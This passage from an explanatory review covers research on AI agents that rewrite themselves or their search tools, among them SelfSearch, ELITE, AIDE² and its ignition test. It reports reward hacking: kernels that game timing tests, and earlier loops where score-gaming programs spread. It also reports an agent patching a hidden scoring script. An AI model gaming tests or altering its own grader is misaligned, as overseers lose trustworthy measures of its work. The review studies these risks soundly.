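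Some of its revisions corrected earlier ones. In one programming task, the agent had written a rule for choosing which solutions to keep, but the rule mistakenly kept the five worst. The agent found the error and restored a discarded solution, which later led to the winning one. In another task, it fixed a faulty check that had been hiding a drop in performance, then changed its instructions to the base model accordingly.

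With the same base model and number of attempts, Organon beat EvoX on all ten programming-contest tasks, by 20.5% on average. EvoX did better on two geometry tasks and on one of four tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. The comparison limited attempts rather than computation, so Organon's agent could make extra model calls to study its results and rewrite itself.

Ahmed and colleagues also report that on 14 of 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent first revised itself. This is weaker evidence that the revisions helped than it seems. The first revision typically came after only four of the 100 attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come later even if the agent had never revised itself. A better test would freeze some copies of the agent halfway through a run and let others keep revising themselves. Ahmed and colleagues leave such controlled tests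 to future work, along with carrying improvements from one task to the next.

### A robot agent that stopped improving

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tests more carefully whether an improver has got better. Its agent controls a simulated robot arm that sorts, stacks and moves objects on a table. The agent has a frozen language model and nine basic tools for actions such as moving the gripper or locating an object. It can make only 14 requests to the model per task, although one request can include several robot actions.

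The system could change only two lists in the agent's prompt. One contained general rules for acting, with no numbers. The other contained facts about the robot, each of which had to cite a measurement. In each generation, a language model called the proposer read the agent's failures on 24 training tasks and rewrote both lists. The system then ran the old and new versions three times on 24 other tasks. It kept the new version if that version passed at least three more attempts than the old one and was no less safe. Touching the table with the arm or gripper counted as unsafe.

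On 33 held-out tasks, each tried three times, the starting agent passed 42 of 99 attempts. In five runs with improved versions of the procedure, the final agents passed between 60 and 84. Most of the gain came with the first or second change the system kept, and then progress levelled off.

The agents had mainly learned to use fewer requests. The starting agent often used one request for each step of picking up an object, while the improved agents put the whole sequence in a single request. They made at least as many robot movements but needed 14–26% fewer requests. All of the starting agent's failures on these tasks came from running out of requests, so this one lesson could fix many of them. Once the agent used its requests well, it had much less left to gain. The lesson also depended on the model. When the model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead, an improved set of rules reduced passes from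 21 to 13.

### Letting the system rewrite its method

Yang and Xu then added an outer loop that could rewrite the proposer's method, a short text on how to analyze failures and write rules. The original method required every rule to save requests or prevent a serious mistake. The tasks, the safety conditions, the model and the outer loop stayed fixed.

Each step of the outer loop went as follows:

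1. A language model read the current method and the results it had produced, then rewrote it.
2. An automatic check rejected methods that contained numbers or task names, or that weakened a safety check.
3. The new method guided two fresh improvement runs of two generations each, both beginning with the original agent.
4. The system tested the two resulting agents on 24 more tasks, three times each, for a total of 144 attempts.
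5. It kept the new method if its agents passed at least four more attempts than those of the current method, were no less safe, and had a lead that was unlikely to be due to chance.

Testing one method this way could take about 800 simulated attempts, which shows how expensive evaluation becomes one level further up.

The loop first ran for three steps and kept none of the three new methods it produced. The original method's agents passed 117 of 144 attempts, while those of the new methods passed 111, 110 and 112. The new methods had accumulated instructions for operating this particular robot, such as how high to hold the gripper. Those instructions belonged in the rules that the method was supposed to help write.

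Yang and Xu added a requirement that the method apply to any robot, and ran three more steps. This time the new methods covered how to improve an agent. Under these methods, the proposer had to group failures by how they wasted requests and fix the biggest cause first. The second new method passed 112 attempts, compared with 83 for the original, so the system kept it. The third passed only 101, so the system rejected it.

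The improvement from 83 to 112 is less impressive than it looks, because the original method had passed 117 in the first attempt, before Yang and Xu slightly reworded it. Its later score of 83 was low mainly because of one unlucky run. Yang and Xu had foreseen the need for an independent check and fixed its rules before running it.

### The final test of the new method

In the final test, the original and new methods each guided three fresh runs, starting with the same agent and using the same budget. This is a swap test of the kind that very few studies of self-improvement include. The table gives the number of passes out of 99 on each of two held-out sets:

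| Method | Run | First set | Second set | Unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 42 | 33 | 0 |
| Original | 2 | 82 | 72 | 0 |
| Original | 3 | 42 | 33 | 0 |
| New | 1 | 79 | 81 | 2 |
| New | 2 | 84 | 75 | 0 |
| New | 3 | 66 | 58 | 0 |

The new method's agents passed 63 more attempts in total on the first set and 76 more on the second. But in two of its three runs, the original method found no change worth keeping and returned the starting agent. In the third, it did about as well as the new method. The new method may therefore find improvements more reliably without finding much larger ones.

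Even the difference in reliability could be due to chance. When Yang and Xu treated each run as one observation, the p-values were 0.15 and 0.10. With three runs per method, the lowest possible p-value was 0.05, so this test would need many more runs to provide strong evidence.

The new method also failed the safety condition, which required it to have no more unsafe attempts than the original. It had two, and in both, part of a robot finger touched the table. That part sits 12 mm below the fingertip position the tools report, so the agent couldn't tell how close it was to the table. Two attempts are too few to show that the new method is more dangerous, and its agents may have had more chances to touch the table because they ran out of requests less often. But the result shows how a system can improve its score while taking risks it can't measure.

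Self-improvement would accelerate only if the new method helped the system find still better methods. The only later rewrite was worse, and the new method guided the proposer rather than the model that rewrites methods. Yang and Xu therefore found one possible improvement to the search method, but no sign that it sped up the next improvement.

### SelfSearch: learning from earlier edits

Some newer systems avoid the burden of evaluation by searching without task scores. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives an agent records of earlier attempts to edit its own code, including its reasoning, tool use, changes and errors. The agent looks for a weakness in how those edits went, changes its code to fix it and checks that the new code works. The new agent then makes the next edit.

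The agent can edit its instructions, tools and most of the code around them. The base model, the spending limits and the program that passes messages between the model and its tools stay fixed. Two lines of agents develop side by side for ten generations. The "capability" line's prompt emphasizes new tools, while the "adaptive" line's emphasizes changing approach when a plan fails. Each agent can read the latest records from both lines.

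In the sixth generation of one run, an agent in the adaptive line built a tool for reading these records. An agent in the capability line copied it in the seventh generation. In the eighth, an agent in that line found that the tool could still return too much text at once and added a limit. Later agents added filters and linked each result to the action that caused it. The final agents never used the tool in 269 benchmark tasks. It was useful only for studying earlier edits, so it is a rare example of an improvement that helps agents make further improvements but doesn't help with ordinary tasks.

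Yang and colleagues tested the agents on coding and command-line tasks that had played no part in the search. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Model family | Starting agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
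| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Most of the agents improved, but these results cover only the starting agent and the agents after ten generations, so we can't tell whether progress sped up, stayed steady or came mostly from the first few edits.

In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues had the starting agent make every edit, while still letting the edits accumulate. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agents averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the full system's agents with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek. This is some evidence that better agents make better edits, but the gap is only about two to four tasks out of 120, and each version ran only once per model family. Removing the records had a similar effect.

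### Choosing changes by reading the code

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that decides which changes to keep by inspecting code. In each generation, a language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. ELITE applies each one separately to the same parent agent. It then compares the seven versions, looks for changes that work well together and writes a new agent that combines them.

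For example, one version reported whether a command had failed but froze when the command produced a lot of output. Another handled long output but did not report failures. The combined agent reported failures and handled long output. Before adopting a new agent, ELITE checks that its code runs and that its tools respond correctly, but it doesn't test the agent on any coding tasks. The base model, the prompts for proposing and combining changes, and these checks stay fixed.

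Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older systems used results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so only the other two benchmarks were held out for them. For ELITE, all three were. The scores are averages over three runs:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during search | Hours | Cost |
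|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The older systems improved greatly on the tasks used to guide them but hardly at all on the others. ELITE did nearly as well on SWE-bench Pro and much better on the held-out benchmarks, at a much lower cost. The exact savings depend on the setup, because the systems had different stopping rules and ran different numbers of jobs in parallel.

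Ren and colleagues also tried choosing the best of the seven versions by testing each on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The resulting agent scored higher than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. This was a single run, but it fits the same pattern that choosing by test scores helps most on tasks like those in the test.

After one of ELITE's runs finished, Ren and colleagues tested the agent from each generation. The first change ELITE accepted raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four raised it by 5 points in total, and two of them lowered it. In the first round, six of the seven separate edits each raised the score to at least 76.7%, so almost any sensible repair would have helped this basic agent a great deal.

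Progress was more gradual in the run that started with Claude Opus 5.5 and a better-developed agent, mini-swe-agent. The score on 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change (one more task solved), 80.0% after the third (four more) and 83.3% after the sixth (two more). These gains are too small to show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Neither run included a control in which the starting agent made all the edits, so the results can't show whether the improver got better.

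### Can self-improvement do without evaluation?

Removing task scores makes each round much cheaper and quicker. ELITE tried about 16 changes an hour with DeepSeek, compared with fewer than four for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. This is a substantial gain because testing can limit the speed of an outer loop, but it is a one-off gain that people achieved by designing a cheaper loop.

Both systems still do some testing. SelfSearch's agents test their own code, and ELITE checks that each new agent runs. When Ren and colleagues removed those checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Simple checks evidently prevent a lot of damage, but they can't detect an agent that runs without errors and solves fewer problems, as happened after two of ELITE's updates.

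The approach may work well because many weaknesses in a basic coding agent are obvious from its code or its failed edits. SelfSearch's agents soon added ways to view part of a file and replace a piece of text, features that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found by running many tests. A language model probably learned from its training on code that these features are useful. Once an agent has them, further improvements may be harder to judge without trying them. The gains with mini-swe-agent suggest that this difficulty doesn't always arise early, but Ren and colleagues also expect later progress to depend more on how agents behave during tasks.

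People who want to know whether such a loop is accelerating would still need to test agents from many generations on held-out tasks. They could do this after the search, so testing wouldn't slow the loop.

### When a better retriever would help the agent that wrote it

Document search illustrates the difference between improving a search tool and improving the agent that builds it. In an experiment by Han Xiao, an agent wrote 144 retrieval programs, with 14 tasks for scoring them and 19 held-out tasks for checking them. Held-out tasks can show whether a program is better at finding documents in general or only fits the scoring tasks. But even an excellent result would not mean that the agent had become better at writing retrieval programs.

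The improvement is recursive only if the agent uses the better retriever for its own work. It could search for earlier programs, error reports or papers about ranking documents, which might help it write the next retriever. The benefit would depend on how much poor retrieval had been holding the agent back. If looking things up takes 5% of its budget, halving that share saves only 2.5% of the budget. Finding a crucial paper that it would otherwise have missed could help far more.

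A swap test could measure the benefit by giving one copy of the agent the old retriever and another copy the new one, then comparing the retrieval programs they write. SelfSearch's agents created a similar feedback loop on a small scale when they used their record-reading tool to study earlier edits and then improved the tool. Yang and colleagues did not test how much the tool sped up later improvements.

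## AIDE²: putting an improved research agent in charge of the next round

AIDE² rewrites a research agent much as SelfSearch and ELITE rewrite coding agents. Its developers also ran a swap test, which most such work leaves out. They put an agent that the system had improved in charge of further improvements and compared it with a human-built agent.

Srikanth and colleagues did this work at Weco AI, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* presents the company's platform, which repeatedly writes and tests code for jobs ranging from fraud detection to speeding up GPU programs. The Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that independent researchers have not yet thoroughly replicated the AIDE² results.

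### How AIDE² decides which rewrites to keep

The inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to make better predictions or designing a better algorithm. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that could make many more attempts for the same money, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's first report on the system. Each step of the outer loop goes as follows:

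1. The outer agent proposes a change to the current inner agent's code.
2. The modified agent works through a set of research tasks, with a fixed dollar budget. It can see a public score for each solution it tries.
3. The system scores the agent's solutions again on hidden data and combines the results into a private grade.
4. If this grade is higher than the current agent's, the modified agent replaces it, and the next step edits the new version. Otherwise the system discards the change.

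Grading on hidden data changed which rewrites the system accepted. About a quarter of the rewrites that it graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores would have accepted them.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The outer agent made 99 proposals in eight days. The system accepted seven of them, and the private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had been improving by hand for two years, scored 0.749.

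The accepted rewrites came at these steps:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 | 6 | 28 | 39 | 47 | 63 | 85 |
| Steps since the last one | 2 | 4 | 22 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 22 |

The first two improvements came almost immediately, and every later one took longer. After the seventh, the loop ran for another 14 steps without finding an eighth. Five of the seven came in the first half of the run. That could easily be luck, since with a constant chance of success at every step, at least five of the seven would fall in the first half about 23% of the time. So the run shows no clear slowdown, and no sign that improvements were arriving faster.

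There was also no reason to expect them to, because the same outer agent made all 99 proposals. Even if the seventh agent had been ten times better than the first at rewriting agents, that would not have affected the run.

### The search tool that the run produced

Srikanth and colleagues call the agent accepted at step 85 AIDE85. Its biggest changes are to how it chooses what to work on and how much of its history it puts into each prompt.

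The starting agent always edited its best solution so far. On one programming-contest task, almost every solution it tried descended from a single draft. AIDE85 has five strategies for writing drafts: make conservative changes, rewrite aggressively, combine several methods, tune a specialist solution, or keep things simple and robust. It labels each draft with its strategy, and later versions of that draft keep the label. In the sorting example, small changes to the 8-second sorter might have the conservative label, and a completely new algorithm might have the aggressive one.

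AIDE85 then treats the choice among the five families as a multi-armed bandit problem. It usually picks a family with UCB1, a version of the upper confidence bound method that the hyperagents also adopted. The standard formula gives each option this value:

m + √(2 ln N / n)

Here m is the option's average result, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries so far. Suppose the agent has tried conservative changes 20 times with an average result of 0.6, and aggressive rewrites 4 times with an average of 0.5. The formula gives conservative changes 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 and aggressive rewrites 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the agent tries an aggressive rewrite next despite its lower average. As the number of tries grows, the bonus shrinks and the averages matter more.

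On 30% of steps, AIDE85 instead picks a family at random, with better odds for families that contain a high-scoring solution. Either way, it then edits the best solution in the chosen family. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution overall using a different strategy, a step Srikanth and colleagues call forking. When a strategy has stopped producing gains, forking lets the agent change its approach without discarding a good solution.

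The second major change is that AIDE85's prompts replace the starting agent's ever-growing history of attempts with a short summary of the original draft and some recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have had bugs, the agent also adds up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts.

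They also fixed a serious flaw in the starting agent, whose runs ended when the prompt grew longer than its model could accept. This happened in five runs on one held-out benchmark, and in 48 runs on another when Srikanth and colleagues allowed a larger budget. The human-built agent never had this problem, so some of the improvement over the starting agent came from fixing something Weco's engineers had already dealt with.

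A few other additions did little or nothing. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed its choice in any of the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues say that the discovered agents are hard to interpret, and that it is unclear which parts help and which are left over from earlier steps. That could become a problem for a long-running loop, as overgrown code did for Eurisko.

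AIDE85 contains a patch that stops one task's hidden scoring script from failing completely when a single test case fails. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised AIDE85's private grade without making it better at research. The patch also means that a rewrite could affect how the scoring ran, which is risky even if this change was harmless.

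### Familiar ideas, and many that failed

Most of the ideas the system tried closely resemble ideas in the research literature. Srikanth and colleagues list examples of rejected proposals from three runs of AIDE², including separate populations that occasionally exchange solutions, tournaments in which a language model judges pairs of solutions, and rules for when to give up and start again. The tournaments lowered the grade by 0.090 and the separate populations by 0.021.

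The system also proposed several ways of combining answers by majority vote but never kept one. The agent repeatedly explained in its analyses that the extra model calls used up money that could pay for more search steps. This result depends on the budget, so voting might have been worthwhile with more money per task.

Even the bandit has a precedent in *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), where an outer loop writes new search methods for an inner loop. One of these methods was a bandit for dividing up effort, according to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*. As with STOP and the hyperagents, the language model was good at finding a standard method that suited the job and making it work. AIDE85's combination of strategies, forking and short prompts may be new, but the run doesn't show that such improvements would keep coming.

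### Results on four held-out benchmarks

The private grade comes from the tasks that the system used to choose among rewrites, so luck probably inflates it a little. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run. AIDE47 is the agent accepted at step 47, and the numbers after "±" are standard errors:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
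|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

ALE-Bench uses programming-contest problems that have no perfect answer, such as planning a good route. MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions and scores the agent by its average percentile. FML-Bench measures the average improvement on 18 machine-learning research tasks. In WeatherBench 2, the agent improves a weather-forecasting program that simulates atmospheric physics, and is scored on how much more accurate the forecasts become.

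AIDE85 did better than the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the improvements were real and general. The weather result is especially encouraging because none of the selection tasks involved anything similar. But it comes from a single task with three runs per agent, and the starting agent's large standard error means that its runs varied widely. The discovered agents may therefore mainly have learned to find a good solution every time.

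The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. AIDE85 was far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the basic agent the run started with. On FML-Bench, where the human-built agent clearly beat the starting agent, AIDE85 only matched the human-built one. Its lead on MLE-Bench was about the size of the measurement error. Matching or beating two years of engineering in eight days is still impressive, and the human-built agent is a fair baseline, since it scored higher on FML-Bench than six other research agents.

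The table also shows the pace of progress better than the acceptance dates do. AIDE47 had already made nearly all of the gains on three of the four benchmarks. The next 38 steps, which included two more accepted rewrites, made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench, where they added 77 points, compared with 177 from the first 47 steps. Progress on these tests therefore slowed in the second part of the run, as one would expect with a fixed improver and an agent whose worst flaws are gone.

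The improvements also worked with other base models. Srikanth and colleagues raised the budget to $20 per run and tested the starting agent and AIDE85 with three models. On ALE-Bench, AIDE85 with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while the starting agent with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796. The gap may be partly due to the 48 runs that ended early because the starting agent's prompts became too long. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 they were within measurement error, perhaps because a strong model needs less help from its harness on that kind of task.

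### Reward hacking fell as the agents improved

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the discovered agents had become better at gaming their scores. They used KernelBench, in which an agent tries to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on a GPU. The agent sees only how fast its kernel runs by itself. They then ran the kernel inside a program that trains a neural network and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

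They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed during training or lost more than half of its speed-up. The four agents each worked on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program:

| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Approximate number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| AIDE47 | 39% | 15 |
| AIDE85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

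This result is welcome because a loop that selects for high scores could easily have made reward hacking worse. H59 in Eurisko and the budget-breaking programs in STOP spread because their loops selected for high scores. In AIDE², an agent that gamed the public score gained nothing unless it also gamed the hidden one, so selection probably favored solutions that worked outside the test. AIDE85 also reminds the base model in every code-writing prompt that hidden data will decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites caused the drop in reward hacking.

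However, the measure counts both kernels that exploit a flaw in the timing test and legitimate kernels that crash in a larger program. The rate would also fall if an agent produced fewer kernels that looked fast. AIDE85's lead over the human-built agent is about three cases out of 38. According to Noqta, Weco's first report gave different rates (63% for the starting agent, 34% for AIDE85 and 42% for the human-built agent) but the same ranking.

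A rate of 32% is still high. If an agent like this ran the outer loop, its "solutions" would be new agents, and some might look better than they were. The private grade would catch many of these, but the loop would waste expensive steps testing them.

### The ignition test

The loop can accelerate only if a discovered agent is better at improving agents than the agent that discovered it. Srikanth and colleagues call this comparison the ignition test. They ran it with AIDE47, the current agent after 50 steps of the main run.

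The test consisted of six new runs of 50 steps each. Every run began with AIDE47 as the agent to be improved. In three of the runs, AIDE47 was also the outer agent, so it began by rewriting its own code. In the other three, the human-built agent did the rewriting. Everything else was the same, which makes this a proper swap test:

| Outer agent | Average final grade | Steps for the average to level off |
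|---|---|---|
| AIDE47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

The final grades are practically identical. The difference in speed is more interesting, because an improver that needs half as many steps would be a big advance. At the pace of the main run, it would save more than a day and a half. The result also depends on when it is measured. On a measure such as imp@k, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare hyperagents, AIDE47 would be ahead after 20 steps and tied after 50.

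Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. With only three runs per agent, they don't claim that AIDE47 needs fewer steps or that either agent is the better improver. Some accounts are less careful and treat the faster progress as established. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, for example, writes that AIDE47 really did converge faster but reached no higher ceiling.

Their caution is justified because an average of three curves can mislead. Suppose two of the human-built agent's runs had levelled off after 20 steps and the third had made a lucky breakthrough at step 40. The average would have kept rising until step 40, even though the typical run was just as fast as AIDE47's.

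The test does make it unlikely that AIDE47 is a much worse improver than the human-built agent. That was a real possibility, since GPT-3.5 had done well on STOP's ordinary puzzle but was terrible at rewriting improvers, and the system had chosen AIDE47 only for its research results. Srikanth and colleagues found no obvious loss of performance when AIDE47 took over the outer loop.

A large advantage in the final grade also looks unlikely, though the test may have been unable to detect one. After accepting AIDE47, the main run continued for another 52 steps and finished at 0.778, almost the same as both averages. All the runs may have been approaching the best grade that Gemini 3 Flash could achieve on these tasks with this budget. If so, even an excellent improver would have finished at about 0.78 and could have differed from the others only by reaching that grade sooner.

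### Why the improved agent might not be a better improver

It isn't surprising that AIDE47 had no clear advantage, because the main run selected for agents that were better at long searches of many attempts that each took little compute. In the held-out tests, an inner run could try up to several hundred solutions. An outer run in the ignition test tried 50 agents, and each had to work through a whole set of research tasks before it was graded.

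Several of the improvements should help less under those conditions. A bandit with five strategies gets only about ten tries per strategy in 50 steps, and the grade for each try is noisy. Shorter prompts save little if most of the money goes to running the modified agents, as it probably does in an outer loop. Forking and a memory for errors might still help, since an outer agent can also get stuck or repeat a mistake.

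The human-built agent was already good at improving agents, so AIDE47 may be far better at it than the starting agent was, even though it only matched the human-built one. Another set of runs with the starting agent in charge would show whether the loop had improved its own ability to improve. The comparison with the human-built agent addresses the more practical question of whether AIDE47 would be worth promoting to the outer loop.

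Even a clear win would have been only a first step towards acceleration. AIDE47 stayed in charge for all 50 steps of its runs, and the better agents it produced never took over from it. On Weco's own scale for self-improvement, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes it, Level 1 means that self-improvement gives better value than human engineering, Level 2 that the improved agent is also a better improver, and Level 3 that progress keeps getting faster on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE², and said in its first report that it didn't think the system was close to an intelligence explosion, according to Noqta. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that some systems in the field have improved how they produce later changes, in limited settings, but that no study has established reliable acceleration.

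### Noise in both loops

The ignition test is hard to interpret because luck affects the results at two levels. In the inner loop, the same agent can find a very good solution in one run and miss it in the next, and the same solution can get different scores if it is scored twice. Both kinds of luck affect the agent's private grade.

The outer loop then uses these grades to decide which rewrites to accept. Suppose the current agent's true score is 0.750, and a slightly worse rewrite with a true score of 0.745 happens to get 0.762. The system accepts it, and every later rewrite builds on the worse agent. Unless the system grades that agent again, 0.762 also becomes the score to beat, so the system would reject a real improvement that scores 0.757.

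Normal variation between runs is a serious problem here because the differences in grade are small. The seven accepted rewrites in the main run raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with this variation, and several rejected proposals fell short by no more than 0.007. Some of those proposals were probably improvements, and one or two of the accepted rewrites may not have been. The held-out results show that the seven rewrites together helped a great deal, but they don't show that each one did.

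One early mistake can therefore send a whole run in a different direction, so a run's 50 steps count as one observation of the outer agent, not 50. The ignition test has three runs for each agent. The robot experiment by Yang and Xu had the same problem and the same number of runs.

More runs would help, but they take time and money. The six runs took 300 steps in total, three times as many as the main run, and would have taken about 24 days one after another at the main run's pace. A thorough comparison would also test the final agent from every run on the held-out benchmarks. At the spending limits Srikanth and colleagues used, that could cost up to $875 per agent for ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 alone, or $5,250 for six agents. They considered the full test too expensive. The number of runs it would need depends on how large an advantage one wants to detect.

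## Do the gains survive equal budgets and unseen tasks?

An outer loop makes many attempts at the tasks it learns from, so its gains may come only from trying more often rather than from a better search tool. Researchers can check this by giving the original tool the same budget and comparing the results.

The two standard ways to spend that budget are parallel sampling and sequential refinement. Parallel sampling runs the unchanged agent several times, each time from scratch, and keeps the best result. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. Sequential refinement starts each attempt from the previous one and its test results. With enough money for twenty sorters, parallel sampling would write twenty new ones and return the fastest, while sequential refinement would write one and revise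 it nineteen times.

Both controls are forms of test-time scaling. They raise the score by using more compute on each task, without changing the tool's efficiency. In the growth model, only a rise in efficiency can speed up the next round, so a gain that these controls can match is not evidence of acceleration.

### Simple searches against elaborate ones

Many search tools keep an archive of programs, choose parents by complicated rules and show the language model several earlier programs at once. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such tool, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler ones on nine mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem.

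The first control was parallel sampling. The second wrote a batch of programs, then put a random selection of those that had run without errors into the prompt for the next batch. Neither control favored programs with high scores, but parallel sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second control did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run could easily have reversed a few of these results, but its extra components gave it no obvious advantage.

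The second control also beat AIDE, the predecessor of AIDE², in six of ten machine-learning competitions with 24 hours for each.

Reformulating the problem helped much more than changing the search method. In one of the nine problems, a program outputs numbers that describe a mathematical function, and the evaluator turns them into an upper bound on a constant, where lower is better. The best bound had been 0.3523, and all the search methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and make it easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both controls all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the earlier one.

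This is a difficulty for self-improving search, because the systems that rewrite their own search tools mostly leave people to define the problem. That helps prevent reward hacking, but people could let an agent widen the range of solutions while a fixed program checks that every bound is valid. If the agent can't widen that range, the loop may be unable to make the largest improvements.

The prompt can also distort a comparison. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement in all three runs with its usual prompt, which is full of expert hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt.

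### Building on the best solution so far

Parallel sampling carries no information from one attempt to the next. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a minimal change to this method. In hill sampling, the model generates a batch of edits, usually 64 or 512, to the best program so far. If the best edited version scores at least as well as the current program, it replaces that program. The search carries only the current program into the next batch.

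Given the same number of model responses, hill sampling clearly beat parallel sampling at packing circles. In under five hours on eight GPUs, it found a better packing than any published method had. It also did best on a problem about overlapping functions, where Beck and colleagues tried adding archives, diversity rules and feedback from running the code. None of these additions improved the results significantly, and most made them worse.

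On a third problem, about sets of whole numbers, all the methods did equally well and fell short of the best known result. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain numbers in the millions. Again, how the search was defined probably mattered more than which method was used.

Counting model responses can hide a large difference in cost, because a prompt that contains five old programs costs much more than a prompt that contains one. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, therefore gave every method 600,000 tokens per problem, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. These are the results on 40 programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

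| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (their version) | 27 | 1402 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |

Independent refinement starts each attempt from the problem statement and revises the program for up to six turns. FlashEvolve, which Xu and colleagues designed, usually starts each new attempt from the best program so far. It stops stalled attempts and sometimes restarts with a different algorithm.

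ShinkaEvolve spent so much on long prompts that it tested few programs, and it also gained less from each one. In a separate test, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve even with twice the tokens. In pooled results from 84 problems across three benchmarks, FlashEvolve beat parallel sampling by 0.65 standard deviations of the variation between runs, but its lead over independent refinement was too small to distinguish from chance. Revising programs in response to test results therefore seems worth the money, but there is no clear evidence that FlashEvolve's additional rules are.

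The same experiments provide some of the best evidence for AIDE². Xu and colleagues repeated its ALE-Bench test with the same base model and $5 per run. Independent refinement scored 1566 (standard error 51), compared with the 1790 that Srikanth and colleagues reported for AIDE85. The two groups used different testing software, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap, because Xu and colleagues' version of the original AIDE scored 1493, only 43 points below the agent that AIDE² started from. So the loop apparently found a search tool that beats a strong, simple control at the same cost per task, excluding the cost of the eight-day search that produced it.

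The best search tool for one kind of problem may not be the best for another. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using 3.1 million model responses. Occasionally editing an older program or using a tree search sometimes improved on the baseline, which was essentially hill sampling, but no harness was reliably best. Versions with all of OpenEvolve's features generally did worse than simpler ones.

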